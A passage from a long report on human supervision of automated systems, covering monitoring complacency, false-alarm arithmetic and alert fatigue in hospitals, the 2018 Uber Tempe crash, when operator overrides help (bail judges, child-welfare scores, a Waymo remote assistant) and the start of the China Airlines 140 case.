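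The crash rate is not a reliable estimate for public roads. The drivers were on a closed track with a safety driver in the car, and some of them said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had deliberately decided not to act, and they might have steered on a real road. The drivers who expected the car to steer and realised too late that it would not are harder to dismiss, because anyone whose car has handled everything so far can develop the same expectation.

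This result complicates the attentional account because these drivers were looking straight at the problem, whereas people miss an engine gauge because they neglect to check it. The evidence on where drivers look is also less settled than the first experiment might suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed. A simulator study, *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, concludes that evidence of inattentive drivers is growing, although its participants were university students and staff on ten-minute drives. A camera that detects inattention by tracking a driver's eyes cannot detect the driver's belief that the car will deal with whatever the driver sees.

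### More automation and harder failures

If reliable automation weakens operators' monitoring, automating more of the job should improve performance when the system works and worsen it when the system fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

He and his colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm like those astronauts use. People moved a load past obstacles by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. In the seventh, it led into a table, and the obstacle warning failed too. People using the autopilot did best while the guidance was correct and worst when it was wrong. The line alone helped on the first six trials and did little harm on the seventh.

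Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea more broadly in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They sorted automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 when every step up in automation improves performance and −1 when every step worsens it.

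With more automation, routine performance improved (an average of +0.51 over 16 experiments), but performance declined when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34 over nine experiments). People's awareness of what was going on also declined (−0.29), though the results varied considerably between studies. The researchers found no degree of automation that gave its benefits without any drawbacks.

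They also separately analysed six experiments in which the automation went from describing the situation to choosing the action. The figure for breakdowns was much worse in these, at −0.90. They suggest that people who still choose the actions keep a better grasp of the situation. This influential finding rests on very little evidence, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that co-wrote the meta-analysis.

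Ranks also hide the size of an effect, because a small but statistically significant loss counts the same as a catastrophic one. A designer cannot use these figures to decide whether the gain on a thousand ordinary days is worth the loss on one bad day. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can deduce from experiments like these how people will perform in a complex system. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should study them directly. Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three tested experts. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect more than any figure for a particular control room.

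### The dispute over complacency

Some researchers accept most of these results but reject the word "complacency". Calling an operator complacent implies that she should have looked more often, and in 2000 Moray and Inagaki asked how often she should look. No operator with several tasks can watch one display continuously, so even one who divided her attention in the best possible way would miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. A researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required.

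A small invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose each check costs the operator $c$ in neglected work, faults arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and an unnoticed fault costs $h$ per minute. If she checks every $T$ minutes, she finds a fault on average $T/2$ minutes after it starts. Her total cost per minute, and the interval that makes it smallest, are

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

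Suppose each minute that a fault goes unnoticed is 50 times as bad for an operator as the effort of making one check. If a fault occurs every 100 minutes on average, she should check every 2 minutes. If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, she should check every 20 minutes. If a researcher counts a fault as missed unless the operator notices it within a minute, the operator misses half the faults with the first system and 95% with the second, even though she is doing her job as well as possible in both cases.

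The Berlin simulation is a partial reply because it provides a standard for comparison, the set of readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Many participants opened fewer than that. But checking all of them is not necessarily the best strategy for someone with other tasks, so even this standard may be too strict.

In the 1993 study, at least one group probably divided its attention badly. Both groups had the same tasks, and it would be surprising if the best strategy led one to notice 82% of failures and the other 33%. The group that did so could have been the one whose automation varied in reliability, if its members watched the engine more than they needed to and neglected the fuel.

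Moray and Inagaki's objection applies less well to the test-track study. A driver who is already looking at the garbage bag saves no effort by failing to recognise that he must steer, so his failure can't be explained as a sensible way to save attention.

Sidney Dekker and colleagues, including Hollnagel, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, meaning an everyday label that passes for an explanation. For example, an investigator might find that a crew missed a warning, say they were complacent, and cite the missed warning as evidence. That claim can't be disproved, and it doesn't explain why the crew was looking elsewhere.

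This is a fair description of many accident reports, but it is less fair to the experiments, where researchers defined complacency by how people monitored and what they missed, and made predictions that could fail. Thackray and Touchstone's prediction did fail, and the explanation that their participants had only one task could itself be tested. Defenders of the concept can also point out that the attentional account predicts the problem will appear when operators have several tasks, the automation is steady, and some time has passed. The word "complacency" still does some harm, because it directs attention to the operator's character, when the experiments mostly changed the operator's workload and the automation.

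A newer term has the same weakness. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 column from the *Financial Times*, reports that two academics at the Wharton business school have coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own. The term covers someone who never checks an answer, someone who checks but overrules her own doubts, and someone who reads the contradictory evidence without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues had good reason to separate these cases, because reminding people to check would help only the first person.

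Companies now rely on people to supervise AI in this way. According to the same column, Amazon has reportedly asked senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes to its software by less experienced colleagues. Those engineers presumably have other work, and most of the changes are probably sound, so they are more like the participants who missed two thirds of the failures than those who had only an engine to watch. Unlike a reading on an engine gauge, code stays on the screen until someone approves it, so a reviewer can spend longer on a doubtful change. Whether reviewers take that time depends on how many changes are waiting.

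## False alarms and what operators do about them

Operators who work with alarms often have too much to react to, whereas those who miss a reliable system's failures have usually had too little. Engineers install alarms because nobody can watch every gauge at once. But when a hazard is rare, most alarms are false, even from an accurate detector. People who keep checking and finding nothing wrong eventually check less.

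### The chance that an alarm is true

Suppose a monitor makes 100,000 checks and a hazard is present in 100 of them. If the monitor detects 95% of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 2% of the 99,900 safe checks, it produces 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. Only about 4.5% of its alarms are true.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is the share of checks with a hazard (the base rate), $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

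$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

With a hazard this rare, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every hazard would raise that share only to 4.8%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 8.7%. The same arithmetic applies to any warning about something rare, including an AI agent's approval prompts.

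An engineer can also raise the threshold, so that the monitor needs stronger evidence before it sounds:

| Per 100,000 checks | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 95 | 80 |
| Hazards missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 4.5% | 29% |

The detector is no more sensitive at the high threshold. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as $d' = z(h) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Both columns give a $d'$ of about 3.7. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

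The high threshold produces about 1,800 fewer false alarms and misses 15 more hazards, or 120 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If operators act on every alarm, the low threshold seems better when a miss is more than 120 times as bad as a false alarm, as it usually would be for a hazard that kills people. If they act on every alarm at the high threshold but on fewer than 84% at the low one, the high threshold stops more hazards. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider the base rate.

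### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes between compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance on it, which means not acting while it is silent. A nurse complies when she goes to the bed where an alarm is sounding, and relies when she stays with another patient because no alarm has sounded. In principle, her compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and her reliance only on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and misses would reduce reliance.

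*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people keep the two separate. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other three had a synthetic voice that announced these failures. The voice made no errors for one group, 32 false alarms and no misses for another, and 32 misses and no false alarms for the third. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

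Misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures checked the gauge themselves and wrongly went along with the aid's silence only 5% of the time. When the aid's voice sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

False alarms affected both how students responded to the voice and what they did while it was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond when it announced a real failure, whereas students with no aid took 0.91 seconds. They were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from safe readings. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded. But even while it was silent, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were still looking at the gauge. In an earlier experiment with simulated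 drones, eye tracking had shown that false alarms drew people's attention to the raw readings.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their evidence comes mainly from the gauge, since the two faulty aids did not differ reliably in their effect on the joystick task. The study was small, with eight students in each group. The false-alarm group heard 72 announcements and the miss group heard eight, so the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the harm. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so students may have judged the aid poor overall without distinguishing its two kinds of error.

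Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler later tested that last explanation in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none. Afterwards, the students learned whether they had answered correctly, so both kinds of error were equally visible. When 90% of the green cues were correct, students relied on them if 95% of the red cues were correct, but not at all if only 75% were. Making the green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to the red ones.

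Visibility alone therefore does not explain why false alarms also make people distrust a system when it is silent. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on a system when they have any reason to doubt it. The students lost accuracy by doing so. With the better cues, they reached a $d'$ of 2.05 in one block and 2.39 in another, but would have reached 3.03 by obeying the cues.

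### What override rates show

Hospital software alerts clinicians to drug interactions, allergies, overdue tests and much else, and a clinician can usually override an alert with a click. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Bedside alarms are often false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures of 85% to 99.4% for the share of clinical alarms that are invalid. It adds that an intensive care nurse can face as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes.

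Computer security has a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. The other 17% would still be more than 700 alerts a day, so many of the true alerts must be trivial. Vectra AI sells products for this problem, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

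An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate. If 4.5% of alerts are true, a clinician who overrides 95.5% of all alerts could be right every time, or could be dismissing nearly every real hazard. Telling these cases apart requires reviewing the patients' records.

A randomised trial suggests that better design could prevent some overrides. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared two alerts about prescribing a beta-blocker, a heart drug. Clinicians dismissed 42 of the 59 alerts from the commercial version, and none of the 59 led to a prescription. They dismissed 40 of the 106 redesigned alerts, and 15 led to a prescription. At that rate the commercial version would have produced about eight prescriptions, so some of its dismissals were probably missed opportunities. Judging the redesigned alert by its logged dismissals would also overstate its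 usefulness, because clinicians let 66 alerts stand but prescribed the drug after only 15.

"Alert fatigue", which researchers usually blame for high override rates, covers different problems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish cognitive overload from desensitisation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Overloaded clinicians have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, while desensitised clinicians stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Overload calls for fewer alerts of every kind, and desensitisation calls for fewer repeats of the same one. Some overrides may not involve fatigue. Security analysts learn which alerts have harmless local explanations and can reasonably ignore them, although they may then miss an attack that looks the same.

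How many false alarms people will accept depends on the hazard. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital doubted that the warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had ever helped them catch a new case. Another said false positives were tolerable for more serious problems. Warnings about rare and serious hazards are often false, so a hospital that removed every alert with an override rate above 90% would remove some that clinicians wanted to keep.

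### How Vanderbilt reviewed its alerts

A designer who sees operators overriding or ignoring an alarm may raise its threshold, limit it to certain cases or remove it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made this a formal programme called Clickbusters. The hospital had 419 alerts in use, which fired 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those weekly alerts interrupted the clinician's work.

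Clickbusters ranked alerts by a burden score: the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. In its example, the flu vaccination alerts fired 39,740 times and had 6,681 such overrides, for a score of 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, scored 4,398. Clinicians and other staff used the score to choose which alerts to review, not to decide which to remove.

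For each alert, a reviewer checked when it fired and why colleagues had built it. The reviewer then looked at a random sample of firings, especially ones that clinicians had not accepted, and read the comments clinicians had left when overriding the alert. Recommended steps also included writing to the people who received the alert most often and checking the medical evidence. After these steps, the reviewer considered whether to remove the alert, correct its logic, reword it or stop it from appearing for patients it did not apply to.

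In two three-month rounds, staff reviewed 84 alerts and cut weekly firings by more than 70,000, or 15.43%. As safety checks, reviewers discussed changes with clinical leaders, tested them before release and kept earlier versions in case they had to restore one. McCoy and colleagues also advise hospitals to try risky changes on a small group first and to monitor related measures of care afterwards. The 15% figure doesn't measure whether patients were safer. It also compares alerts before and after the changes, without a similar hospital that left its alerts alone.

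Vanderbilt later automated part of this review. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* used records of how clinicians had responded to alerts to suggest changes to when alerts fire. The suggestions that experts approved could have removed 9.3% of firings. The manual reviews had already found some of the same changes, which is some evidence that both methods work. The experts' approval matters because a program trained on overrides can't easily distinguish an irrelevant alert from one that busy clinicians dismissed too quickly. Without expert review, the program could remove warnings where clinicians are most likely to make mistakes.

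### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit took a riskier approach to false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

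The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it recognised an emergency.

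The software then held back its emergency braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software was supposed to use the second to verify the hazard, and the operator could use it to take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began.

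When the second ended, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It couldn't, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay alone doesn't explain the death. The larger failure was that the software did not recognise sooner that a person was crossing the road. It had only 1.2 seconds to brake, and because it could increase its deceleration by at most 5 m/s² each second, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s². On a rough calculation, braking at once under those limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

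The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have compensated for this failure, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving. It did so because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

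That left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a video on her phone and had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and the operator had completed it 73 times. People tend to stop watching after steady experience like this. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put a second person in each car.

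The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned action may be reasonable in a developmental system, where engineers expect errors. It objects that Uber removed layers of protection without making sure the remaining one worked. After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then eliminated it, let the software brake to soften an unavoidable collision, and kept Volvo's systems switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

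Investigators traced the braking delay to Uber's concern about false alarms and did not report that operators had complained about them. The crash therefore shows what can happen when designers suppress a response, but not how operators' feedback leads them to do so. Vanderbilt's reviewers examined individual alerts and could restore them, whereas Uber applied one rule whenever the system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, even if the emergency was real.

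### Graded alarms

Engineers don't have to choose a single threshold. A likelihood alarm has several levels, and each indicates how probable the hazard is. The two thresholds in the earlier example could produce a "caution" when the evidence passes only the lower one and a "warning" when it passes both:

| Signal | Number per 100,000 checks | Hazards among them | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
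| Warning | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| Caution | 1,813 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Silence | 97,907 | 5 | 0.005% |

An operator can respond to warnings immediately and check cautions when she has time. She catches 95 hazards if she checks every caution soon enough, as with the low threshold, and still catches 80 if she ignores them all, as with the high one. The grading gives her information that a single alarm would not, though it does not improve the detector. It helps least when a hazard needs an immediate response, because she can't leave the cautions until later.

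The experiments on compliance offer some indirect support. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students responded fastest to the aid whose alarms were always true, even though it missed 32 of 40 failures. People may also respond quickly to an alarm level reserved for strong evidence. But students in the luggage-screening task stopped relying on green cues when too many red ones were wrong. Frequent false cautions could likewise make operators keep checking the raw readings while the alarm is silent.

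Alerts are also worth grading by severity, as well as by probability. The clinicians at Brigham and Women's wanted more intrusive alerts for more serious risks. A 1% chance of a fatal drug reaction may justify an interruption, while a 30% chance of a minor billing error does not. Conklin and colleagues describe a proposed security display for submarines that would show a detected rootkit (software that hides an intruder's access) in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware. Some of the alerts would never clear because they come from the way the system was installed.

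The proposed solution is to vary how much the operator sees. Software would handle routine alerts and ask the sailor to check one step of some cases and the whole of others. It would send the hardest cases to a team on shore when the submarine could communicate. It would hold back more low-value alerts when the crew was busy and show more alerts when outside connections made an attack more likely.

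Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether this works, and they acknowledge that hiding alerts could make the crew complacent. They therefore require the software to keep every alert it handles by itself for later audit, and to send the operator a regular sample for review. An override log doesn't record how people would have judged alerts they never saw, and the sample would supply some of those judgements.

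## When an operator's intervention helps and when it does harm

Operators can make matters worse by interrupting a system that was doing the right thing or by responding badly to a real error. Whether supervision makes a system safer depends on how often operators make these mistakes and how often the system errs.

### A condition for intervening

Five quantities are enough for a first estimate:

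- $e$ is the system's error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong.
- $d$ is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the operator notices and acts on.
- $s$ is the chance that her correction works.
- $f$ is the share of correct actions that she needlessly interrupts.
- $h$ is the chance that a needless interruption does harm.

Her interventions prevent more failures than they cause when

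$$e\,d\,s > (1-e)\,f\,h$$

Suppose an operator notices 33% of errors, as people did in the 1993 experiments when the automation's reliability was constant, and 80% of her corrections work. Suppose she also interrupts 2% of correct actions, and 10% of those interruptions do harm. Only the 33% figure comes from an experiment.

| Per 100,000 actions | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 200 |
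| Errors she notices | 330 | 66 |
| Failures she prevents | 264 | 53 |
| Correct actions she interrupts | 1,980 | 1,996 |
| Failures she causes | 198 | 200 |
| Failures in total | 934 | 347 |

The operator behaves the same way in both columns. When engineers cut the system's error rate to a fifth, she has fewer errors to catch but about as many correct actions to interrupt. She prevents 66 more failures than she causes with the worse system, but causes 147 more than she prevents with the better one. She prevents as many as she causes when the system's error rate is about 0.75%. The better system is still worth having, since it fails 347 times under her supervision instead of 934, but it would have failed only 200 times unsupervised.

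Rearranging the condition shows how accurate an operator has to be:

$$\frac{e\,d}{(1-e)\,f} > \frac{h}{s}$$

The left side is the number of warranted interventions for each needless one. The right side is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so this operator breaks even if just one intervention in nine is warranted. She meets this lenient standard with the worse system, where about one in seven is warranted, but not with the better system, where about one in 31 is. An attentive operator can still do more harm than good. The invented operator near the start of the report, who caught 90 of 100 errors and interrupted 999 correct actions, would prevent 72 failures and cause 100 if her corrections prevented failures and her needless interruptions caused them at the rates used here.

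The condition counts all failures as equally bad, which they rarely are. With the better system, the operator is still worth having if a system failure does more than about four times as much damage as a failure she causes. Braking needlessly on an empty road risks little compared with letting the car hit a pedestrian, so a driver can reasonably brake on weak evidence. The difference is smaller on a crowded motorway, where needless braking is riskier.

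Operators also change their habits as a system improves. If this operator needlessly interrupted only 0.5% of correct actions instead of 2%, and still noticed a third of the errors, she would just about be useful again. But operators tend to watch a system less as they come to trust it, so she would probably notice fewer errors too.

Measuring $f$ outside a laboratory is difficult because nobody knows what the system would have done without the intervention. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, describe interviews with 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during testing. The drivers had learned to steer, brake and take over early because they expected the software to behave unpredictably. Many of these takeovers would look needless in a log because the error never happened, but some may have prevented a crash.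 Mukherjee and colleagues also repeat a warning that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators, who then think the car is more reliable than it is.

### Overriding a recommendation

An operator has to be right more often when the advice she supervises has only two possible answers. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release a defendant detains them instead. The override either corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a right one, so $s$ and $h$ are both 1. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are warranted.

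In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest before trial and one for the risk of missing a court date. It recommended detaining everyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They overrode 18% of all recommendations.

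Two problems make it hard to say whether the overrides were good. The first is that a strict judge will see less misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people she releases because she releases fewer risky ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

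That comparison has the second problem, because some of those people were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below that score.

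Angelova and colleagues found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm's ranking. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The version of the study they published in a journal in 2025 has the same main findings.

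The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while on release, although that offence gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

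A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise, and years of experience don't distinguish the better judges from the others. The only notable difference in background is that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The findings depend on the assumption that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. A judge who released a mother to keep her children out of care would look unskilled on this measure, even if the judge knew the risk. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for several definitions of misconduct and several groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that such hidden aims explain the whole gap.

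#### Staff who resisted wrong scores

The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence in favour of overrides. Its hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score between 1 and 20. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

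A software fault made some scores wrong, mostly because database queries returned zero where there should have been a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 71% of the reports that belonged in the highest-risk group, up from 58% before the county introduced the tool. They investigated 66% of the reports that it flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those that it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more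 than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the staff's suspicions were often justified.

These staff had an advantage over the bail judges because they had heard the call or read its details, and they could open the county's records and see the entries that the software had turned into zeros. The judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and much of it consisted of factors the algorithm had already weighed. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes.

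The two systems also made different kinds of error. A person can find a missing history of earlier abuse reports by looking it up. A defendant's future behaviour is uncertain even when every input is correct, and people are generally worse than statistical models at weighing such inputs. Operators therefore seem likely to help more by checking a system's facts than by trying to improve its predictions using the same facts. Angelova and colleagues cite another study consistent with this, in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

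Neither study is conclusive. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly measured whether staff agreed with the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. They know what a visit found only for families the county investigated. Staff still investigated most of the reports with a mistaken mandatory flag, though many of those families may have been at fairly high risk anyway. Because the researchers studied a fault after it happened, they could not vary the conditions to see which one protected the staff.

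#### Reasons for overriding besides accuracy

An operator may follow advice without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released person commits a crime, the judge is more exposed to blame for having gone against the algorithm's advice than for having followed it.

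Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct barely changed, so the temporary fall in overrides did not indicate better judgement.

#### The wider experimental record

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, their business school, it covers 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better when people outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

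Two of the experiments reported in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) illustrate the difference. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%, so giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. In a test of identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. People who can barely spot a fake review have no good basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject, whereas people who know birds can presumably tell which ones look wrong.

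Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test. The combination did beat people working alone on average, so a hospital whose only alternative is an unaided doctor could still gain from an AI that the doctor supervises. The finding that the combination did worse than the better of the two matters most where the AI could lawfully and safely work alone and someone proposes adding an operator as a precaution. The operator then needs some skill or information that the AI lacks.

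### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Some companies have moved the operator out of the vehicle. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. In an unclear situation, the software can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice but doesn't drive the car.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. State law requires drivers in both directions to stop, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus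 while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but the assistant's answer led it to pass illegally. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied. NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not explained why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the scene or answered too quickly, and each would call for a different remedy.

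A company has good reason to use remote assistants in this way. If the software refers only low-confidence cases, its error rate on them is much higher than on ordinary driving, so, by the condition above, an operator is more likely to help. But a wrong "Yes" here would only have kept the car waiting a few more seconds, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past children who might have been crossing. A single answer may therefore be enough reason to keep a car waiting, but it is a weak reason to let the car proceed.

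The assistant's mistake does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 cars over a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. All the affected cars had received the new software by the time of the recall, about a month before the January incident.

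A count of violations can't separate the software fault from wrong answers by assistants, because both make a car stop and then pass the bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that the regulator is now examining whether the update worked, because most of the violations happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants. The rate of wrong answers is not public, so nobody outside the companies can estimate whether assistants prevent more errors than they cause.

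### When person and machine act on the same controls

The condition ignores the possibility that a failed correction makes matters worse. Suppose that each of the 20% of corrections that fail does as much extra harm as one more failure. With the 1% error rate, the operator still prevents 264 failures, but her failed corrections add the equivalent of 66 and her needless interruptions 198, for a total of 264, so her advantage disappears.

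Corrections are especially likely to go wrong when the operator and the automation move the same vehicle at the same time and neither gives way. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) distinguish traded control, where the person and the automation do the task at different times, as with most autopilots, from shared control, where they do it together. Two airline accidents show the danger of an incomplete handover in a system designed for traded control.

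#### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported on the accident in 1996. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to cancel the go-around mode, but the first officer did not manage to cancel it. The crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active.

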